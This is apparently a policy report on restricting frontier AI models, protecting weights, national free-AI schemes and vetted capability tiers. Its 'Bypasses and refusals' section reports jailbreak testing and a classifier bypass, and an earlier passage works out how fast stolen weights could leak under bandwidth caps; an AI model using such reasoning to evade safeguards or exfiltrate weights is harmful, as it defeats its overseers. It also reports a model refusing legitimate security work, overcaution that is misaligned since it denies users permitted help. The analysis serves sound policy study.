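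A rival that stole a model's weights would have the entire model at once, without needing to imitate it. Vetting recipients helps little once copies leave the developer's control. In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan, and Meta had no way to recall them.

Unauthorised users can also reach a hosted model through an approved organisation, for example with an employee's password or a contractor's login. Reports have described China-linked access to Mythos, but the claim is disputed and is not a documented case.

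### Guarding a few users or millions

A developer can check 150 organisations much more thoroughly than it can check the public. Suppose a service has 20 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and a detection system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 200,000 honest ones. About nine in ten flagged accounts would be honest, and the developer would have to investigate every flagged account or cut off a lot of paying customers.

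With 150 organisations, the developer can telephone each one, agree in advance how it will use the model, and have a person review anything unusual. It can also require stronger logins and hold a named person responsible. A request for an attack on a power station's control system is easier to judge when it comes from a company whose contract covers that power station than when it comes from a stranger.

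Limiting access to a small group of organisations still leaves a weakness, because each one brings in staff and suppliers. If each of the 150 organisations let 50 people use the model, 7,500 people would have access, and a state could get in through any one of them. An intruder's requests would still go through a system that records them, and the developer could close the account without disturbing anyone else.

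### Protecting weights from a state

A criminal who wants model weights usually has to find a mistake in the developer's security. A state can also recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before it arrives, or spend years looking for unknown flaws in the developer's software. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to attack the weights. It also defines five levels of security, the highest of which could stop the most important operations of the most capable states. RAND concluded that protection against such attackers would need much more investment over several years.

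The developer's main security measures are to keep few copies of the model, store them on computers with very limited outside connections, and restrict who can access them. It also checks its suppliers and hardware, and pays outsiders to try to break in. No single measure is enough, since even honest employees can lose passwords, and a dishonest administrator can get around a secure computer's protections.

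Restricting a model to fewer users helps protect its weights as well as its answers, because the developer can set a lower cap on outgoing data. The weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the text of its answers. If 150 vetted organisations each received 100 million tokens of answers a day, at four bytes per token, the total would be 60 gigabytes a day. With outgoing data capped at twice that amount, a thief who secretly used all the spare capacity would need about 47 days to copy the weights, and the developer could notice in that time. A public service that sent out 50 times as much text, with a cap also set at twice its normal traffic, would have enough spare capacity for a thief to copy them in less than a day.

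Much of the cost of strictly isolating model weights would come from slower research. Developers copy weights to many computers so that staff can run experiments, and isolation would make this harder. If it made 1,000 researchers 10% less productive, and each costs the company $1 million a year, the loss would be $100 million a year, before any spending on buildings, guards and special hardware. A large developer could afford this, since Woodward and Rogoyski expect one frontier training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

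The lost time would be harder for the developer to absorb. Working 10% more slowly would set it back about five weeks a year, so after four years it would have given up roughly the five months of lead that the security was supposed to protect. If theft is likely, that is still better than having the newest model stolen. A sensible compromise is to apply the strictest protection only to the few models whose loss would matter most, and to let researchers work more freely on the rest.

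### Does leakage make restriction pointless?

Critics of restrictions can point out that every estimate in the table is shorter than a year. The capability is then available anyway, as a free download with safeguards that users can remove. By that time, honest customers have done without the model, and foreign customers may have found another supplier. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. Much of its case rests on the GLM-5.3 hacking results that an American developer reported in September, so it does not independently confirm them.

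The committee also describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to the public reports it cites, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, the attacker did not need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly find that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Restricting access to the newest model would not stop attacks like these, but better basic security would stop many of them.

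Lower prices make the same problem worse. In AISI's comparison, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far, but an attacker looking for weak targets can use it to try about 70 of them for the price of one attempt with Opus.

Supporters reply that a temporary restriction can have permanent results because a flaw that a bank repairs in June stays repaired when GLM-5.3 arrives in August. Fasano and colleagues make this argument for Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while few others had comparable tools. AISI also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, though the repairs had barely begun when Anthropic announced the model.

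Leaks weaken this argument less than critics suggest, because they vary greatly in how much access they give. Someone with a resold account gets a monitored service that can be cut off at any time, and a rival who distills a model gets an imperfect copy after months of work. Only stolen or published weights give outsiders the full model. Restrictions can still keep most criminals from using a capability for several months, even if some accounts get through.

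The argument that restrictions buy time is much weaker when a government has no particular use for that time. Qian examines how large a lead over China the United States needs in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that American companies can slow down for safety reasons only by as much as they are ahead, so the lead should be as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer.

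A government that restricts a model to gain time for repairs can judge how long the restriction should last. It can estimate how long banks and software companies need, compare that with the four to eight months in recent tests, and lift the restriction when the repairs are done or an open model catches up. If the aim is only to stay ahead, the government has no clear point at which to stop. It could go on restricting a model after foreigners can download an equivalent, while customers at home still need permission.

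## Guaranteeing the population a minimum level of access

A government that reserves the strongest models for vetted users can still guarantee its whole population a minimum level of access to AI. South Korea plans to launch the largest programme of this kind on 15 December 2026, and Malta has been giving away ChatGPT subscriptions since May.

To set a minimum, a government has to decide who qualifies, which model they get, how much they can use it, who supplies it, how long the guarantee lasts and who pays. Each choice limits the others. Broadband planners face the same difficulty. Beck and Moore (2021) argue in *Universal Digital Services Through Basic Broadband* that how widely a service reaches is linked to how much it has to do. Requiring live video calls, for example, rules out some of the cheapest and most resilient ways of connecting everyone, so a more basic service could reach more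 people. The AI equivalent of a video call is an agent, which works through a long task by itself and uses far more computing power than a chatbot answering a question.

Broadband also shows what a legal guarantee can look like. Since 2020, people in Britain have had the right to request a connection of at least 10 megabits per second, and some providers offer cheaper "social tariffs" to households on low incomes. Connection speed is easy to measure, but a minimum for AI is harder to define, because a promise of a particular model goes out of date and a promise of a number of requests doesn't account for how much they vary in size. Most of the cost of broadband is in laying the cable, whereas every answer from a model uses chips and electricity.

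### Vouchers or a public service

The most developed proposal is Špecián and Špeciánová's (2025). Out of concern that AI will widen existing digital divides, *Universal Basic AI Access* calls on governments to ensure equitable access to frontier capabilities. A government could either give people vouchers to use with commercial providers (UBAI-Light) or provide the AI service itself (UBAI-Heavy). The paper also considers a gradual route, in which a government starts with the benefits it can deliver now and builds the capacity for a larger public role in case it needs one.

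Vouchers are quick to introduce, and the provider pays for improving the model, but the government has to accept the provider's prices and terms. Public provision gives the government more control, but it then has to find chips, secure the service and keep the model up to date. A government that starts with vouchers could also find it harder to switch to public provision later, because its citizens will have got used to one product and stored their work in it, and its officials will have learned little about running a service.

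Guaranteeing everyone frontier capabilities would also conflict with strategic control, unless the public version left out the abilities the government wanted to reserve. None of the programmes so far offers such a guarantee.

### South Korea's AI for All

South Korea combines the two forms, with the government paying for chips and private companies running the service on mostly Korean models. In August the Ministry of Science and ICT selected three groups of companies, led by the telecoms operators SK Telecom and KT and the messaging company Kakao. On 2 December the ministry confirmed that the service would launch on 15 December, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s ‘AI for all’ launches Dec. 15*. SBS's *'모두의 AI' 이달 15일 출시…"유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달"* reported that on 1 December only people working on the services were testing them.

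The Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao* sets out the rules for operators:

- **Use:** Essential functions must be free and without usage limits.
- **Models:** At least half of the model use must come from independently trained Korean models, and at least another 30% from other Korean developers.
- **Foreign models:** Operators may use them to a limited extent, but without a subsidy.
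- **Duration:** Government support runs until 31 December 2030.

Naver Cloud, a major contender, decided not to apply and said it wanted to focus on other projects.

The services are meant to let users order official certificates, apply for welfare benefits, and make bookings and payments, as well as chat. Kakao will offer its service inside KakaoTalk, the messenger that nearly everyone in the country uses. SK Telecom will let people who struggle with apps use its agent by phone call and text message, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026). KT also plans to offer its service through televisions, according to OhmyNews' *전국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI'로 확정... 15일 선보인다*.

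The programme is partly a response to the fear of losing access to foreign models. About 23 million South Koreans use generative AI, but only about 2 million pay for it. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) reports that the government wants to guarantee access in case foreign companies raise their fees or restrict use. SK Telecom's chief executive, Jeong Jae-heon, said in September that daily life could come to a halt if access to foreign AI were blocked (Segye Ilbo's *전화·카톡·검색으로 쓰는 국산 AI… ‘모두의 인공지능’ 개발 속도*).

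The programme is also industrial policy. The government expects Korean models to improve as more people use them, so it sets quotas for domestic models instead of paying for the best service available.

### Malta, Singapore, Estonia and Canada

Malta's scheme is the closest to a voucher. Residents aged 14 and over who finish a free online course of about two hours get a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal, which includes the Copilot assistant (Government of Malta, *Malta first in the world*, 2026). The offer will also extend to Maltese citizens abroad, according to OpenAI (2026). The University of Malta helped develop the course, which is available in Maltese and English, and participants log in with their electronic identity.

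Singapore also ties access to training. According to its Ministry of Finance, the 2026 budget promised six months of premium AI tools to people who take selected courses, so that they learn by using the tools. Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* limits the offer to citizens aged 18 and over.

Estonia started with schools, where its AI Leap programme gives upper secondary students and their teachers access to learning platforms that include ChatGPT and Gemini (Eesti Elu's *Estonia Among the First to Nationally Integrate AI into Schools*). Participation is voluntary, but 99% of upper secondary schools took part in the first year, the programme's chief operations officer told an Irish parliamentary committee (Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*). The organisers are keeping younger pupils out until they have an impact study.

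Canada has made the least specific promise. Its national strategy, also called AI for All, offers "trusted AI agents" to every post-secondary student and entry-level training to the rest of the population. The Prime Minister's announcement gives no supplier, budget or starting date for the agents and does not define "trusted". The choice of supplier matters because Canadian users, like everyone else, lost access to Fable 5 in June.

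| Country | Who qualifies | What they get | Supplier | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Everyone | Chatbot and agent without usage limits | Three groups of Korean companies | State support until the end of 2030 |
| Malta | Residents aged 14 and over who finish a course; citizens abroad | ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal | OpenAI or Microsoft | One year |
| Singapore | Citizens aged 18 and over who take an eligible course | Premium versions of AI tools | Commercial providers | Six months |
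| Estonia | Upper secondary students and teachers | Learning app, ChatGPT and Gemini | Several, including OpenAI and Google | No end date announced |
| Canada | Post-secondary students | "Trusted AI agents" | Not announced | Not announced |

### How far 512 chips go

South Korea is starting with 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or one for about every 45,000 of the country's 23 million generative AI users. Most people need a chip for only a few seconds at a time, so many can share one.

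The Korea Times' *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (2026) estimated that one Nvidia B200 chip could serve 45,000 people. According to Nvidia's figures, a B200 generates about 10,000 tokens per second with a medium-sized model of 70 billion parameters, so it can answer 200 people at once if each receives 50 tokens per second. The newspaper assumed that a typical user asks four questions a day and receives 500 tokens in reply to each, which takes 40 seconds in total, and that peak demand is six times the daily average. About 125 of the 45,000 people would then be receiving an answer at the peak, which is within the chip's capacity of 200.

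AI agents could overwhelm the service. The research firm Gartner estimates that they use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as chatbots, according to ZDNet Korea's *'무제한 AI 요금제' 저무나…쓴 만큼 돈 내는 시대 온다* (2026). If use rose fivefold, peak demand on each chip would be about three times its capacity. From 2027 the government will pay for about 2,000 chips, or one for every 11,500 current users. That would be enough for agents at the low end of Gartner's range, but at the high end demand would still be nearly five times capacity. Larger models, such as SK Telecom's A.X K1 with 500 billion parameters, would further reduce the number of users each chip can serve.

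The ministry, more cautious than the newspaper, expects the 2,000 chips to serve about 10 million people, according to Money Today's *'AI for All'* (2026). That is 5,000 users per chip, compared with 72,000 under the newspaper's assumptions. The lower figure would make sense if the ministry expects people to use agents heavily. At the ministry's ratio, the first 512 chips would serve only about 2.6 million people. *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year* (Han and Shin, 2026) reports that the three groups are aiming for 5 million monthly users each by December. If they succeed and those users are active, the operators will have to add chips of their own, switch to smaller models or give up the promise of unlimited use.

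### What it costs

The South Korean government has set aside 250 billion won (about $170 million at 1,450 won to the dollar) a year from 2027 to 2030. For 2027, it plans to spend 170 billion won on renting chips, give 10 billion won to each of the three groups, and use the remaining 50 billion won to connect agents from other developers. Spread over 10 million users, the budget comes to about $17 per person per year. This excludes the operators' own spending and the cost of developing the Korean models, which the government supports through a separate programme.

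Malta's scheme would cost far more per person at list price. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States, and Malta has about 575,000 residents, according to NDTV's *Free ChatGPT Plus For Everyone?*. A year's subscription for every resident would cost $138 million. This is an upper bound for residents, because children under 14 don't qualify, many adults will never take the course, and the government may have negotiated a discount.

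The actual cost so far is probably a small fraction of that. By early November about 32,000 people had finished the course, and if they all chose ChatGPT Plus, their subscriptions would cost $7.7 million at list price. Haqqin.az's *Мальта первой в мире сделала ChatGPT Plus бесплатным для всех граждан* gives a similar budget for the programme, €7 million, but the Maltese government has not published what it pays OpenAI. Singapore's scheme looks about the same size. GovTech, the government's technology agency, estimates that 70,000 citizens a year take state-funded AI courses. If all of them qualified, six months at $20 a month would cost $8.4 million.

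A large country could not easily copy Malta. ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for all 52 million South Koreans would cost about $12.5 billion a year at list price, more than 70 times the budget for AI for All. The comparison is inexact because ChatGPT Plus includes some use of a frontier model, but the difference in cost helps explain why a larger country has reason to rent chips and accept weaker models instead of handing out subscriptions.

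### Take-up and effects

More than 29,000 people in Malta had started the course after seven weeks, and 15,839 had finished it and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By November, about 50,000 had applied and about 32,000 had finished, according to an answer in parliament reported in the Maltese newspaper Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. The number finishing each week fell from about 2,300 in the first seven weeks to fewer than 1,000 afterwards.

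Between 5% and 6% of Malta's residents have completed the course. This is a respectable result for a voluntary scheme in its first six months, but it is far from universal access. The published figures count course completions, not how many people still use their subscriptions.

The course may be a barrier. More than a third of applicants had not finished it by November, though some still may. GovTech cites a study of workplace adoption of Microsoft's Copilot in which nine in ten learners valued formal training but seven in ten skipped the structured introduction, preferring to experiment or ask colleagues. A compulsory course teaches people about risks they might otherwise miss, but it probably also loses some people who learn best by trying.

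The learning app in Estonia's AI Leap programme became available to all of the programme's roughly 20,000 students in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. Fewer than one in five students were therefore weekly users after about two months. This may understate their use of AI, since they can also use other chatbots. The programme planned to expand to 38,000 students in September, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Leap Estonia*.

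None of these programmes has yet shown that it improves learning or work. Estonia set up a trial to measure the effect on learning, with findings due in late 2026. South Korea will have its first evidence of demand only after 15 December.

### Do free versions already provide a minimum?

Most people who want a chatbot already have one for free. About 21 million of South Korea's 23 million users pay nothing, and ZDNet Korea reported in April that fewer than 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million users had a paid plan. In Malta, more than 91% of students already use AI every week, according to Illum's *Aktar minn 91% tal-istudenti jużaw l-intelliġenza artifiċjali kull ġimgħa*. Merali's experiment suggests that having any model matters much more than having a newer one. A government that buys premium subscriptions for people who already use a free chatbot may therefore get only a modest improvement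 for its money.

However, free versions last only as long as companies want to offer them. ZDNet Korea reports that OpenAI expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026 and that AI companies were considering higher prices, tighter limits and advertising. A public service partly protects people against such changes, and its value depends on how likely they are.

The case for a public minimum is stronger for people who use no AI at all. More than half of South Koreans don't use generative AI, although free chatbots have existed for years, so price cannot be the main obstacle for most of them. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) points to language, accessibility and digital skills as barriers, and argues that universal access will not happen by default. SK Telecom's phone service addresses some of these barriers.

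South Korea's plan for distributing chips may work against the goal of minimum access. From March, the government will probably give more chips to groups with more subscribers and activity, according to Han and Shin. An operator that persuades a million older people to ask one question a week by phone could lose chips to one that attracts heavy users of ChatGPT. To reach people who have no AI, the government should also count how many of an operator's users are new to it.

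### Depending on the supplier

Malta's minimum depends on two American companies, OpenAI and Microsoft. Silvio Schembri, the economy minister, refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI because it contains commercially sensitive information, though he offered to let an opposition member of parliament read it in confidence. Voters therefore cannot check the price, or whether Malta has any remedy if the service stops. The first free subscriptions will run out in 2027. Unless the government pays again, users will have to pay the normal price or lose the service, so the scheme could become a long free trial of the companies' products.

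Estonia's use of both ChatGPT and Gemini protects schools against a price rise or outage at one company, but not against an American order like that of June 2026, which could apply to both companies at once.

South Korea has reduced this risk the most, because no foreign government can withdraw models that Korean companies developed and run. The service still relies on Nvidia chips. An export ban would stop new deliveries but not switch off chips already in the country. Baek Jun-ho, chief executive of the Korean chip company FuriosaAI, wants Korean chips to eventually produce 70 to 80% of the service's tokens.

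Even so, this backup would replace only part of the lost access. If foreign services disappeared, all 23 million users might turn to a system planned for 10 million. The operators could keep it running by limiting each person's use, and the ministry could set those limits in advance. In a cutoff, a smaller emergency allowance for everyone would be more useful than a promise of unlimited use that the system lacked the chips to deliver.

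### A minimum that falls behind

A minimum level of AI access needs a rule for keeping it up to date, because few people would now accept a language model from 2020. By comparison, a broadband connection of 10 megabits per second can still do most of what it did then.

Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, told the cabinet on 1 December that the new services had reached 90% of the performance of foreign paid versions. In the remarks reported by SBS and OhmyNews, he did not name the test or the foreign models. The choice of test can greatly affect such a comparison, as it did when CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5. Segye Ilbo reports that the government and the participating companies doubted they could overtake foreign models soon, and planned to compete through knowledge of Korean life and links to public services.

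A government could set the minimum as a maximum lag in months, requiring, for example, that the public model never be more than a year behind the best one on general sale. Merali estimates that a year's lag would reduce users' output by about 8%. The estimated loss was smaller on tasks that required several steps with other software, but people in that experiment used the models through a chat window, so the loss may be larger with today's agents. Countries without a strong developer could probably meet such a rule with open-weight models, which evaluators have found to be four to eight months behind when they come out.

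Subscriptions give people new frontier models automatically, but limit how much they can use them. *돈 냈는데 '사용 한도 초과?'⋯챗GPT·클로드, 얼마나 쓸 수 있나* (최, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that, for some types of work, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could send about 5 to 45 messages every five hours to GPT-6 Astra, or about 250 to 2,000 to the lighter GPT-5.6 Luna. A free year of ChatGPT Plus therefore provides a little use of the best model and much more of a weaker one. OpenAI can change those amounts during the year, so a government that wants a dependable minimum has to specify the amount of use in the contract as well as the product.

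South Korea faces a different problem after 2030, when state support ends. The government expects operators to earn their own income by then, perhaps from advertising, though people in the industry have questioned whether a government-backed service should carry advertisements. Unless a rule limits the model's age, an operator funded by advertising could save money by keeping an older, cheaper model in use.

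## Combining open public access with restricted capabilities

A developer can give the public its newest model without the most dangerous abilities by offering the model in two versions. Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered the same model to everyone as Fable and to vetted users as Mythos, and only the safeguards differ. Each version is a capability tier, meaning a version with some abilities blocked or unlocked for one class of user. OpenAI sorts its users in a similar way through a programme called Daybreak.

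### How one model becomes two

When Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older Claude model answers it and the user sees a notice. A programmer can get help from Fable with a spreadsheet, then from the older model with a question about malware. At the June launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the older model, so most people got the same performance as Mythos users.

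Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who slightly tricks the classifiers will usually get help with routine work inside that margin, while getting working exploits takes a much better trick. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so it also blocked more requests from honest users.

In biology, the margin at first covered almost every question because good and bad uses are hard to tell apart. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could then answer questions about symptoms or lab results, but an older model still handled virology,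 toxicology and molecular design.

One of the June safeguards limited help with developing frontier language models without notifying users when it took effect. The programmer Simon Willison, who wanted Anthropic to drop this category of safeguard altogether, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them. Anthropic conceded that hiding the safeguard was "the wrong tradeoff" and made it visible.

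When training version 5.2, Anthropic also limited the model's gains in some AI-research skills, such as improving the architecture of language models. Help Net Security reports that performance in those areas is about level with Opus 5.5. Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, vetted users cannot gain an ability that training left out.

### Who gets the restricted version

Anthropic's scheme for security professionals had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

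| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
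| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the US government |

An individual shows a passport or similar document, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. A company that wants Red Team Access has to confirm that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices, and provide evidence of its competence, such as security certifications. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every level. Biologists apply to a separate programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government.

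Participants normally have to let Anthropic keep their data. The default for Mythos is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic uses this data to look for misuse across many requests, since an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking steps. Companies with strict confidentiality rules disliked this, so Anthropic is testing a version that monitors data in the customer's own storage. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no retention, which weakens the monitoring.

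OpenAI's Daybreak has two levels. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* describes Daybreak Blue as the entry point for most company security teams. Blue gives them OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as finding flaws and analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for approved partners who do penetration testing and check whether exploits work. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* reports that Red members also get a model OpenAI trained for security work. Anthropic's restricted tier, by contrast, uses the public model with safeguards removed.

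OpenAI restricts Daybreak to authorised defensive work, and customers may not build it into products for others. In September it promised to offer Blue at half the standard price to every verified US government body, from federal agencies to tribal governments (*OpenAI's Expanding AI access and cyber defense (2026)*). They can also apply for Red at full price.

Anthropic widened access further in August by giving people the results of Mythos without the model. A company with an enterprise subscription can have Mythos scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The company never types a prompt, so it can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access. This approach works well for repairs, but it doesn't help testers who have to try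 unexpected things.

### What Project Glasswing found and what developers fixed

Project Glasswing gives the fullest record of what vetted users have done with a restricted model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, six weeks after the project was announced. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

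Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. These are programs whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. The number of serious flaws shrank at every step towards a repair:

| Open-source flaws by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
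| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic passed on without a human check because maintainers had asked for them directly. Maintainers had fixed only about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic pointed out that most were still within the 90 days that developers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and it acknowledged adding work to an overloaded system.

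By September the 90 days had passed for everything reported in May, but an outside review still showed few confirmed fixes. Writing for the security company VulnCheck, Patrick Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The ledger listed 2,736 of Anthropic's 26,153 findings, including 202 marked as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Even 421 is under 2% of all the findings.

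The Cloud Security Alliance reported that projects had fixed 97 flaws of all severities as of May. Reaching the dashboard figure of 421 by early September would mean about 20 fixes a week, and at that pace the 2,096 waiting flaws would take about two years to fix.

Maintainers also judged many of the flaws to be less serious than the model had. Of the findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

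Anthropic's later tests suggest he was partly right about the size of the advantage. In November the company tested models on 1,829 publicly known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

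The open-source figures leave out repairs that partners made to their own code, which seem to have gone much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning product, which then ran on the public model Opus 4.7, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. These companies could repair their own programs at once, whereas an open-source flaw has to wait for a volunteer. Restricted access has therefore helped most where organisations own the code and employ people to fix it. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits to groups that patch open-source software, but credits for model use don't address the shortage of people.

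### Bypasses and refusals

Before the launch, outside testers had limited success getting past Fable 5's safeguards. One tester sent harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. That test covered only single requests. On longer tasks, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a short testing period.

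Anthropic's repaired classifier stops over 99% of attempts to use the bypass that led to the June order. If one attempt in 100 got through, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker. A high block rate protects much better when the developer also notices the blocked attempts and closes the account.

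Blocked attackers also get an answer from the older model. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's evaluations of version 5.1 ran on that fallback model. An attacker who succeeds this way gets the abilities of Opus 4.8, not Mythos, but CyberScoop calls those abilities impressive, though not unique.

Fable 5 began refusing legitimate work on the first day. Valentina Palmiotti, who runs offensive security research at IBM, complained that it rejected anything loosely related to security, even reading a blog post. Another researcher said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards (SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*). A figure of 5% of sessions is an average across all users, so it understates the effect on a security engineer, who may trigger a classifier all day, while an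 accountant may never trigger one.

In September, Anthropic measured how much its safeguards reduce performance on programming tasks. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and the public version, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8%. Both use the same model, so the safeguards eliminated about one in twelve successes. Paddo adds that the tasks were unrelated to hacking.

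Refusals have fallen quickly since June. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, and about 60% fewer again with Fable 5.2. If both reductions apply to the same users, roughly 16% of the original interventions remain, though the two measurements cover somewhat different products. Part of the first reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 could not do. Anthropic says the newest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones.

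### Who is left out and who has a say

In April, a small security team could get Mythos only if it worked for one of the chosen organisations. Since October, an independent bug hunter with a paid subscription has been able to apply and expect an answer in two days. The higher levels remain hard for small firms to reach. A testing company without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. Anthropic also excludes users of its free plan.

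OpenAI has promised $1 billion worldwide for subsidised access, training and support for what it calls frontline defenders. Such funding helps a rural hospital only if someone on its staff has time to read the results.

Foreign defenders have had to wait for political approval as well. While Mythos 5.1 was open only to American organisations, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government on access for others. A government with a say over who gets access can use it to reward friends or pressure them. Chicago Policy Review predicts that American AI will become an alliance benefit that Washington can expand, attach conditions to or withdraw. The White House briefly asked developers to keep new models from British testers, which was a mild case because the request concerned the order of testing. A government could make a similar request while negotiating over tariffs or defence spending.

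### Drawing the line by country, user or capability

Consider how three people would fare if they asked a frontier model to find a flaw in a program and write an exploit for it:

| Who is asking | Line by country (Americans only) | Line by user (vetted only) | Line by capability (no exploits for anyone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team at a Canadian hospital | Refused everything | Gets both, after a check | Finds the flaw, gets no exploit |
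| American criminal | Gets both | Refused, unless he fools the check | Finds the flaw, gets no exploit |
| Spy with a stolen login from an approved American company | Gets both | Gets both until someone notices | Finds the flaw, gets no exploit |

Restricting access by country treats the hospital worst and the criminal best, so it is a poor way to prevent hacking. It is better suited to denying a rival state's industry the general benefits of a model. Restricting access by user gives the best result for honest experts but costs the most to run. Restricting capabilities needs no identity checks and stops the spy, but it also stops the hospital's team from testing whether a flaw is dangerous. Anthropic combines the last two approaches by blocking exploits for the public and exempting people it has checked.

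Restricting access by both country and capability produces what Chicago Policy Review calls export-grade intelligence, with different countries receiving different versions of the same American system. Washington has sometimes sold allies capable but more controlled weapons while keeping the best for itself. But a fighter aircraft stays largely the same after delivery, while a developer can change a hosted model every day. Chicago Policy Review therefore proposes that allies settle in advance what determines their level of access, when Washington can reduce it and what protects them from a sudden cutoff. In return, allies would accept common security standards, report incidents and control who uses the model.

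How much buyers lose by using an export-grade model depends on which capabilities it lacks. If it lacks only exploit-writing and similar skills, most foreign customers lose very little because they rarely need those skills. If the whole model is a year out of date, Merali's estimate implies that every user takes about 8% longer to do a task than with the newest model, including the great majority who pose no danger. A general delay therefore makes sense for a government that wants to slow foreign economies, but makes little sense if its concern is hacking.

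### Moving the line

The line between Anthropic's public and restricted versions has moved about once a month since the summer:

| Date in 2026 | What changed for people outside the vetted group |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and kept it from the public |
| 9 June | Fable 5 became public, with security and biology requests going to an older model |
| 7 August | Fable 5 began answering most everyday health and biology questions |
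| 21 August | Enterprise customers could receive the results of Mythos scans |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 could find vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them |
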